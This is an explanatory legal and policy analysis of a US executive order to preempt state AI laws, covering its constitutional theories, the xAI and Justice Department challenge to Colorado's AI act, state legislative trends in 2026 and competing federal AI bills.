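The argument for state power starts with accountability. People complain to their state legislator or attorney general when a scammer clones a relative's voice or a chatbot harms their child, so those officials should be able to act. The order's defenders reply that companies sell the same models nationwide, so one state's rule affects people who had no vote there. Kevin Frazier of the University of Texas School of Law, whose argument the Washington Examiner summarized, adds that companies cannot realistically train a different model for each state. This is a good objection to state rules on how developers train their models, but a poor one to a Utah rule on chatbots for Utah's children, because a company can change what its service does in one state without retraining the model.

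States can also try different rules and learn from the results. The Republican governors called states "laboratories of democracy", and Colorado's experience shows that a state can correct a mistake, since it replaced its AI act before the act took effect. Critics answer that large states end up setting the rules for everyone, because companies find it easier to follow the strictest big state's rules everywhere. Gizmodo's *Ron DeSantis Proposes AI Bill of Rights* reported that the R Street Institute, a centre-right think tank, accused DeSantis of helping to let "Gavin Newsom and Zohran Mamdani run America's AI marketplace". Newsom, California's governor, and Mamdani, New York City's mayor, are both Democrats. DeSantis cannot easily answer this criticism, because any constitutional power he defends for Florida also belongs to California.

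Most of the objectors also held that Washington should displace state rules only by passing a law that sets a federal standard. Supporters of preemption reply that companies must pay to comply with many sets of rules while Congress deliberates, and that small firms without legal departments suffer most. Senator Thom Tillis, the only senator to vote for keeping the moratorium, told The Dispatch that a patchwork would put "a little bit of water in our gas tank" while China accelerated. The cost to small firms is a good reason for Congress to hurry and for states to exempt them, but it doesn't give the president a power he otherwise lacks.

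The demand for a federal standard to replace state laws is a matter of policy more than law. Wesley Hodges of the Heritage Foundation told TIME that such a sweeping ban on state laws without a replacement standard had no precedent. But Congress has passed similar bans on a smaller scale. In 1978 it barred states from regulating airline fares and routes while ending most federal control over them, and in 1998 it stopped states from imposing new taxes on internet access.

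### Burdens on interstate commerce

The administration's main legal theory is the dormant Commerce Clause. To win, the government must show that a state law favours local businesses over out-of-state ones, or that its burden on interstate commerce is "clearly excessive" compared with its local benefits. The second test comes from *Pike v. Bruce Church* (1970), in which the Supreme Court struck down an Arizona rule that would have made growers pack their cantaloupes in the state.

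The Court made such challenges harder in *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023). California had banned the sale of pork from pigs kept in very small pens, including pigs raised in other states. Out-of-state producers supplied nearly all of California's pork and would have to change their barns to keep selling there. The Court rejected their challenge and held that a law's effects in other states do not by themselves make it unconstitutional.

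The conservative writers Jipping and Malcolm point out that state AI laws treat companies alike wherever they are based, which defeats the simplest version of the government's case. Andreessen Horowitz relies instead on *Pike* and argues that laws such as New York's RAISE Act, which resembles SB 53, add little safety for their costs. Bullock replies that this is a policy judgment, and he doubts that a federal court would replace the New York legislature's view with its own.

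The theory has some support. In *Ross*, six of the nine justices said that the *Pike* test still applies to laws that do not discriminate. A commentator writing for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, suggested that the order might revive the use of the Commerce Clause against state technology laws with effects beyond the state's borders, but accepted that legislation would last longer.

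Defenders of the order can also cite older internet cases. In *American Libraries Association v. Pataki*, a federal court struck down a New York law on online adult material because publishers could not tell which readers were in New York. Harvard Law Review's *Executive Preemption and the Dormant Commerce Clause After Pataki and Paxton* argues that this reasoning is out of date because companies can now locate their users and adjust their services by state. Its argument holds for chatbots and hiring tools but is less persuasive for a law that dictates how a developer trains a model. The Justice Department would have its best chance against a law of that kind.

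### Federal rules and regulators

The Task Force may also sue over state laws that existing federal regulations preempt. The government would have to identify a regulation that Congress authorized and show that the state law conflicts with it, or that the federal rules leave no room for state rules. Few federal AI rules exist. Bullock notes that companies could already have sued on this ground, and at the time of the order he knew of no such case against the best-known state AI laws.

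Under the FTC's newer "truthful outputs" theory, the government must show that a state law requires a company to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to them, which the FTC Act forbids. The Colorado AI Act, the theory's main target, banned only differences in treatment that were already unlawful, and none of its provisions required a false answer. ZwillGen's *Trump Executive Order Targets State AI Laws* (2025) argues that there is no original "truthful" output for a state to corrupt, because developers train models extensively after the first stage to shape their answers. The law firm also notes that the FTC used to warn companies that algorithmic bias could itself violate the FTC Act.

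For the FCC to preempt state AI laws, the government must show that Congress gave the agency power over AI models. The Communications Act covers telecommunications and information services, and Bullock (2025), in *Legal Issues Raised by the Proposed Executive Order on AI Preemption*, argues that AI systems are neither under existing precedents. Lawrence Spiwak, who strongly supports preemption, studied the question and called stretching the act that far "a Quixotic exercise in futility." Recent Supreme Court decisions make the government's case harder, because judges no longer defer to an agency's reading of an unclear statute and expect agencies to have clear permission from Congress on questions of great importance.

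### Compelled disclosure

The First Amendment limits a state's power to make companies publish information. The state needs a good enough reason, and how good it must be depends on the information. Under *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), states have wide freedom to require factual and uncontroversial statements about what a business sells. Courts are much stricter when a law makes a company give its opinion on a disputed subject. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), the federal appeals court that covers California blocked parts of a state law that made social media companies report how they defined and handled categories such as hate speech and misinformation.

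Simon, Levi and colleagues suggest in *White House Launches National Framework Seeking To Preempt State AI Regulation* that the Task Force could also challenge state limits on biased results by arguing that a model's outputs are protected speech. Because the speech belongs to the companies, a developer would be a more natural plaintiff than the Justice Department, and a court might ask whether the government has any right to bring the claim.

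### Conditions on federal money

The government has a stronger legal case on grants, though still not a very strong one. In *South Dakota v. Dole* (1987), the Supreme Court let Congress withhold 5 percent of highway money from states with a drinking age below 21. Congress must state such a condition clearly, and the condition must relate to the purpose of the money and not amount to compulsion. In *NFIB v. Sebelius* (2012), the Court found compulsion for the first time, because Congress had threatened to take all Medicaid money from states that refused to expand the programme.

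In both cases Congress had set the condition. Congress set no condition about AI for BEAD, so the government must first show that NTIA may add one, and then that AI laws are related to broadband. Bullock finds the order's argument for such a link hard to take seriously. He also cites a November 2025 ruling in which a federal court in Rhode Island threw out immigration conditions that the Transportation Department had attached to its grants. The court found that the department had exceeded its authority, acted arbitrarily and violated the Constitution's Spending Clause.

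The states would have a harder time challenging conditions on BEAD funding. Congress exempted the programme from the usual law against arbitrary agency decisions, and told courts to overturn NTIA's choices only for corruption, fraud or misconduct. States could argue that these protections don't cover an agency acting outside its powers, but courts rarely accept that argument. Bullock gives the states "at least a decent chance". An argument from *NFIB* would probably add little, because one-off broadband grants are far smaller than Medicaid funding. For other discretionary grants, the outcome would depend on how much freedom Congress gave each agency.

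A state might give in even if it expected to win, because a lawsuit could delay its funding for years. More than 160 legislators from 28 states said in a letter that they needed the non-deployment funds for uses including telehealth, cybersecurity and training telecom workers, according to Route Fifty's *Trump AI preemption order likely to face legal challenges*. Daniel Cochrane and Jack Fitzhenry had pointed out during the moratorium fight that small conservative states with large rural populations need BEAD money, while California and New York can do without it. The threat therefore puts the most pressure on states that Republicans govern.

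### How the theories apply to SB 53

SB 53 covers developers that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations, and places most of its duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. Their safety plans must address catastrophic risks, including an incident that kills more than 50 people. The table ranks the order's theories by their strength against SB 53, starting with the strongest. It leaves out grant conditions, which could cost California money but could not invalidate the law.

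| Theory | How it applies to SB 53 |
|---|---|
| First Amendment | The law compels developers to publish and report information about risk |
| Dormant Commerce Clause | The law treats all developers alike, and many of the largest are Californian, so it hardly favours local business |
| FCC authority | A federal disclosure standard would overlap with the law, but the FCC would first need power over AI models |
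| Existing federal regulations | No federal regulation in force at the time of the order conflicted with these duties |
| FTC Act and "truthful outputs" | The law does not require a model to change any answer |

The First Amendment argument is the strongest because SB 53 makes companies write about a danger whose seriousness people dispute. A developer that considers catastrophic risk speculative must still explain how it manages that risk, and could compare itself to the social media companies in *X Corp.* California would reply that the law lets developers choose their own methods and requires only that they describe them accurately. The state would probably win on incident reports, which are factual and go to a government office, but the published plans are more open to challenge.

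The commerce argument is weaker because the burden is small. SB 53 requires safety protocols that Bullock describes as "of the sort that every frontier developer already creates and publishes". Frazier's point about state-specific models does little to strengthen the argument, since a company can publish one plan for the whole country without altering its model.

### Why Congress could do what the president cannot

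Two days before the signing, Sacks argued on X that Washington can override state AI laws because it has authority over interstate commerce, according to LAist's *Trump seeks to preempt state AI laws via an executive order*. The federal government does have that power, but the Constitution gives it to Congress. The president can enforce the laws Congress has passed and ask courts to apply them, but he cannot make a law that Congress has not passed. OpenAI, which wanted preemption, told the White House in March 2025 that preemption "will require an act of Congress", according to the Washington Examiner. A year later, Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, came close to the same view when he said that the certainty innovators need is "something only congress can provide", as quoted in Michigan Public's *Trump wants a deadlocked Congress to move on AI* (2026).

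A federal statute would remove most of the order's legal problems. Congress could set a national disclosure standard, give the FCC or another agency power over AI models, and attach clear conditions to new grants. It would not need to prove that a state law discriminates or burdens commerce excessively. It would still have to respect the First Amendment, and it could not order state legislatures to stop passing AI laws. In *Murphy v. NCAA* (2018), the Supreme Court struck down a federal law barring states from legalizing sports betting because Congress may regulate people and companies but may not command legislatures. Congress could avoid that problem by giving AI developers a federal right to operate free of certain state rules, as it did for airlines. The Tenth Amendment, which DeSantis and Fiefia relied on to oppose the order, would not protect a state's AI law from such a statute.

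## What did the order change in its first year?

The administration carried out only two of the order's main instructions in the first six months. Attorney General Pam Bondi set up the AI Litigation Task Force on January 9, 2026, a day before her deadline (Baker Botts, *March 2026 Federal Deadlines That Will Reshape the AI Regulatory Landscape*, 2026). The White House published its proposal to Congress in March. The Commerce Department missed its deadline for listing "onerous" state laws, which delayed most of the remaining instructions.

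Axios' *Trump's missed AI deadlines* (2026) reported on April 24 that neither Commerce's list nor the notice on broadband money had appeared. On June 22, WLF (2026), a free-market legal foundation, published a commentary by Andy Jung that said both were still missing. But AI Law Wiki's *News Commerce Dept State AI Laws Assessment 2026* (2026) says Commerce published its list on March 11 and names SB 53 as one of the laws on it. The wiki is almost certainly wrong. March 11 was only the deadline, and another of its pages, AI Law Wiki's *News March 11 2026* (2026), says the FTC issued its policy statement on the same day, nearly four months before the FTC proposed one.

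| Instruction | What happened |
|---|---|
| AI Litigation Task Force | Set up on January 9, 2026 |
| Commerce's list of "onerous" laws | Still unpublished on June 22 |
| Notice on leftover broadband money | Still unpublished on June 22 |
| Conditions on other grants | No sign by mid-June that any state had lost money |
| FCC proceeding on a disclosure standard | Still waiting for Commerce's list on June 22 |
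| FTC policy statement | Proposed on July 1, with comments open until July 31 |
| Proposal to Congress | Published in March |

Axios charitably attributed the missed deadlines to how little time agencies had to devise novel policies that could survive in court. Publishing the threatened list would also have ended states' uncertainty about it and given them something definite to challenge.

The FTC's draft policy statement covers "suppression of accuracy" in AI systems. The commissioners voted 2–0 to approve the notice, which Inside Privacy's *FTC Seeks Comment on Proposed Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy* (2026) dates to July 1. The FTC's theory is that people expect an AI model to pursue the goals they give it, so a company deceives them if it secretly steers answers towards another objective. Ordinary errors do not count as deception. In its announcement, the FTC (2026) gave Colorado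 as an example of a state that appears to coerce companies into altering outputs, and argued that federal law impliedly preempts such state laws where they conflict with it.

According to Arnold & Porter's *FTC's Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy* (2026), a company can avoid liability under this theory by plainly telling users its model's objectives, as long as it doesn't bury the notice in its terms of service. This weakens the case for preemption, because a state hasn't forced a company to deceive anyone if the company can adjust its model to comply and be open about doing so. The FTC could respond that state laws still obstruct federal policy by pushing developers to make changes too complicated to disclose fully, but no court had tested that argument when the draft came out. Developers might also challenge the FTC under the First Amendment, because deciding what counts as "ideological"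 steering would require the agency to judge how they design their models' answers.

In its four-page March proposal, the National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence, the White House asked Congress to preempt state AI laws that "impose undue burdens" and to protect children, intellectual property and free speech. Axios called it more a list of priorities than a plan. The proposal fulfilled section 8 of the order but left Congress to resolve nearly all the issues that had defeated the moratorium, including what should replace the state laws.

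### The Colorado case

In its one known court action against a state AI law, the administration joined a lawsuit brought by Elon Musk's company xAI. On April 9, 2026, xAI asked a federal court in Denver to block the Colorado AI Act, which was due to take effect on June 30. xAI argued that the act compelled speech and discriminated by viewpoint, regulated business outside Colorado, was too vague, and violated the Fourteenth Amendment's guarantee of equal protection, according to *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* (Cooper, Weaver and colleagues, 2026).

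The Justice Department moved to join the case on April 24 and took up only the last claim. It argued that the act would push companies to discriminate on purpose to even out results, because it held them responsible for unintended differences in how their systems affect people of different races or sexes. It also argued that the act directly authorized discrimination by exempting systems used solely to widen a pool of applicants or customers to increase diversity or redress past discrimination.

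The first argument holds only if a company cannot even out results without looking at anyone's sex or race. Sometimes it can, by dropping a criterion that has little to do with the job, such as a penalty for gaps in employment. The second argument is stronger because the act itself contained the exemption, but it applies only to that clause, not to the duty of care that companies objected to most.

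The order does not name equal protection as a ground, so the claim fits only the catch-all, which Ropes & Gray's *Examining the Landscape and Limitations of the Federal Push* (2026) quotes as laws "otherwise unlawful in the Attorney General's judgment". The department did not argue that the law interfered with interstate commerce, although Trump had put that theory first and xAI had already pleaded it. This somewhat supports the lawyers who had doubted the theory from the start.

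It is unclear whether the Justice Department was carrying out the order when it joined xAI's challenge to Colorado's AI law. Its press release mentioned neither the order nor the Task Force, though one official repeated Trump's complaint about false results (Justice Department, 2026). The department didn't immediately answer when asked about the connection, according to Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law*. The National Law Review nevertheless described the intervention as the first federal move to invalidate a state AI law under the order.

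On the day the department intervened, Colorado's attorney general, Phil Weiser, joined it and xAI in asking the court to suspend the case, because legislators might soon replace the act. In their motion, quoted by StateScoop (2026), Weiser promised not to enforce the act, or any replacement, until he had finished writing the rules to implement it. Three days later a magistrate judge, Cyrus Chung, agreed to the pause. Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk's xAI Seeks Injunction* (2026) reported that the state could not penalize violations until 14 days after a ruling on xAI's request for an injunction. Cooper and colleagues describe Weiser's promise as protecting xAI in particular, while Bloomberg Government describes the pause as general.

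The judge approved a pause that all the parties wanted and did not decide whether the act was constitutional. Jung therefore overstated the outcome by calling it the Task Force's first win and writing that the court had "fully blocked enforcement".

Governor Jared Polis signed the replacement, SB 26-189, on May 14. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026), the new law drops the old framework for "high-risk" systems and covers automated tools that "materially influence" important decisions about people. Companies that use these tools must meet disclosure and documentation requirements, and consumers gain certain rights. For the first three years, the attorney general must give a company 60 days to fix a violation before taking action against it, according to McDermott's *Colorado AI bill signed after predecessor's enforcement blocked*.

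The National Law Review attributed the effort to replace the act partly to pressure from the administration. The lawsuit may also have sped up the process, since legislators introduced the bill on May 1 and the Senate passed it six days later. But Colorado's leaders had wanted to change the act for some time. EPIC's *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* notes that Polis and Weiser had both criticized the act, that legislators had already postponed it, and that Polis had even supported the moratorium in Congress. A state working group published the outline of a replacement on March 17, more than three weeks before xAI sued, according to Proskauer's *Major Developments Put Colorado's AI Law on Ice Ahead of Implementation* (2026).

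The case was still unresolved in the autumn. xAI does not have to ask for its injunction until 28 days after Colorado adopts final rules, and those were still in draft on October 26, when the US Chamber of Commerce submitted objections to them. Crenshaw (2026) complained in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* that businesses would see the final version only shortly before the law takes effect on January 1, 2027. On that timetable, xAI's request would probably be due in January. EPIC, a privacy group, thinks the new law may have made some or all of the original claims moot. But McDermott expected xAI and the Justice Department to challenge the new law too, and the FTC has already said the law raises similar concerns.

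xAI has had less success in California. It sued in December 2025 to block AB 2013, a state law requiring developers to disclose information about their training data. A district court refused an injunction, and by late April 2026 the company had taken the case to the Ninth Circuit. The refusal is an encouraging sign for SB 53, which also rests on disclosure, though of a more contested kind.

In mid-June the Associated Press reported that the White House had given no indication of having enforced the order, either by challenging a state's AI law in court or by withholding money (ABC News, *Trump tried to block state AI regulations*, 2026). The government had joined a case brought by a private company, xAI, in Colorado, but did not cite the order as its reason. This is consistent with the report if enforcement means the government bringing its own case under the order. Jung thinks the distinction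 matters in practice because the Justice Department relied on xAI as a plaintiff and would face greater difficulties alone.

In November the Justice Department announced another AI task force, which is easily confused with the first. Its job is to coordinate the department's criminal and civil enforcement involving AI, according to *Justice Department creates new task force to police AI misuse* (Dille, 2026).

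### What the states did

New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act on December 19, 2025, eight days after Trump signed the order. It was the country's second law on frontier models, after SB 53. Illinois legislators went further in 2026 with a bill requiring developers to hire an independent auditor each year to check whether they follow their own safety policies. Its sponsor, Mary Edly-Allen, dismissed Trump's threat, saying that Illinois is "pretty independent." The bill passed almost unanimously, with Republican votes, and in mid-June it was awaiting Governor JB Pritzker's decision.

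States as a whole kept legislating on AI at close to the previous year's pace, according to Brennen's (2026) comparison of the first halves of 2025 and 2026 in *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026*. Niparko (2026), in *AI Regulation in 2026*, gives much higher numbers from the National Conference of State Legislatures, with 1,539 AI bills introduced and 280 enacted in 2026. The two counts evidently use different definitions of an AI law, so the difference between the 280 and Brennen's total of 159 for 2025 isn't evidence of a surge.

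| Brennen's count, January 1 to July 1 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI laws enacted | 121 | 109 |
| States enacting them | 39 | 29 |
| Data-centre laws enacted | 27 | 28 |

The fall from 39 states to 29 is the best evidence that the order discouraged states from passing AI laws, but it isn't strong evidence. Ten of the states without a new law were still in session. Among the others, Texas, Montana, Nevada and North Dakota hold no regular session in even-numbered years. New Mexico's session in those years lasts at most 30 days and is largely confined to the budget, as Niparko notes.

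The amount of broadband money at stake does not clearly explain which states held back from passing AI laws. States that had passed them by July had an average of $742 million in BEAD funding, compared with $921 million for the rest, which is the pattern we would expect if the threat to that money had worked. But Brennen calculates that the pattern would reverse once California, which was expected to legislate later in the year, joined the first group. Party also made little difference. About 61 percent of the states under full Republican control had passed an AI law, compared with 69 percent of those under full Democratic control.

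State AI laws changed more in subject than in number. Broad laws against algorithmic discrimination almost disappeared, while fourteen states, eight of them under Republican control, passed laws on companion chatbots or similar services. Only California and New York had done so in 2025. Republican bills were more likely to require strong age checks and parental oversight. Republican and Democratic states also restricted health insurers' use of AI, and states including Oklahoma, Alabama and Idaho tightened rules on data centres.

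This is roughly what the order's drafters would have wanted, given its exemptions and its attack on Colorado. Brennen thinks the order may have steered states towards the exempt subjects, but adds that both would have attracted attention anyway. Parents were suing chatbot companies and voters were complaining about electricity bills regardless of the order. Governors had also been vetoing or stalling the broadest AI bills before it was signed.

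The White House may have had more effect by calling state legislators. Axios reported in April that officials were intervening in Republican states to change AI bills they disliked, and described the calls as an improvised, "whack-a-mole" substitute for a federal policy. Counting enacted laws reveals little about this pressure, because the count doesn't show why other bills died in committee. In Utah, a bill by Doug Fiefia that would have made AI companies publish safety and child-protection plans failed during the 2026 session. Bloomberg Government's *AI Bills Stall in GOP States Despite Lingering Safety Concerns* quotes the former Democratic congressman Brad Carson, who expected Republicans to keep pushing such bills but wondered whether the people at the "choke points" would "get intimidated". Fiefia said he wasn't discouraged and might return with a stronger bill.

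### The dispute on the right after Sacks

The policy continued after Sacks, whom Bannon blamed for the order, left his post in March. The Justice Department joined xAI's lawsuit a month later, a move Sacks praised on X, and the FTC published its draft in July. If Sacks had been misleading an unwilling president, as Bannon claimed, the effort would probably have faded after he left.

The administration changed its mind about frontier models. On May 21 the White House pulled a planned executive order on reviewing them, but Trump signed one in June. By early July, according to Brennen, the administration had restricted or delayed the release of some of the most advanced models on national-security grounds. Officials who had drafted an order dismissing catastrophic risk as speculation were now acting on a version of that risk. They still opposed state regulation of the same models, so their argument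 with the populists had shifted from whether the danger was real to who should deal with it.

On September 15, Bannon and Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont, who is on the left, both called for restraint on AI at a meeting in Washington. Their agreement doesn't amount to a joint defence of state laws, because Congress could impose restraint as easily as the states could.

In the November midterms Democrats won both houses of Congress. The results partly supported both the Republican strategists who had feared a backlash over AI and Byron Donalds, who had not. Transformer's *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (November 2026) judged that AI did not seem to have decided votes outside some local races and ballot measures, which supports Donalds. But it also found that the AI industry's campaign groups had done poorly and those favouring safety rules had done well.

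### From preemption to federal rules

Congress had made one serious attempt at a compromise before the election. In June, Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft of the Great American AI Act. It would have barred states for three years from specifically regulating the development of AI models, but let them regulate how companies sell and use AI and apply their general laws. Governor Cox of Utah had made a similar distinction between building a model and selling it. Utah could have kept its chatbot rules, but California would probably have had to suspend much of SB 53, and New York much of the RAISE Act.

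Key members of both parties attacked the draft within days. The House Commission on AI and the Innovation Economy said it could not serve as a basis for "productive dialogue", and its Democratic co-chair, Valerie Foushee, denounced any attempt to preempt the states. Anthropic, an AI developer, also had reservations and wanted courts to read preemption narrowly and resolve doubts in the states' favour. A Senate bill from Todd Young, an Indiana Republican, and Maria Cantwell, a Washington Democrat, would put a federal centre in charge of developing voluntary best practices. Jung thinks this could eventually crowd out state rules without an explicit ban.

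Pressure for federal rules kept growing, but without the preemption that the White House wanted in exchange. On September 24, a bipartisan group of 26 attorneys general urged Congress to immediately establish a comprehensive framework for AI development, according to *Attorney General Ellison calls on Congress to protect Americans* (Minnesota Attorney General's Office, 2026).

By December 4, members of Congress had put forward three major proposals on frontier AI, which Transformer compared in *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws. Trahan, who had helped write the three-year ban in June, now backed one of the three, a revised FRONTIER Act that sets no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to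 get approval before releasing an advanced model.

The third proposal, the SAFE AI Act, is the closest to what Bannon had asked for. It would place government evaluators inside AI companies, make developers liable when their models harm third parties through unintended actions, and let the government limit how fast capabilities grow. Most of its measures would not start for 18 months. In early December it was still a discussion draft with one Republican backer. To become law, it would need either Trump's signature or enough votes in Congress to override his veto.
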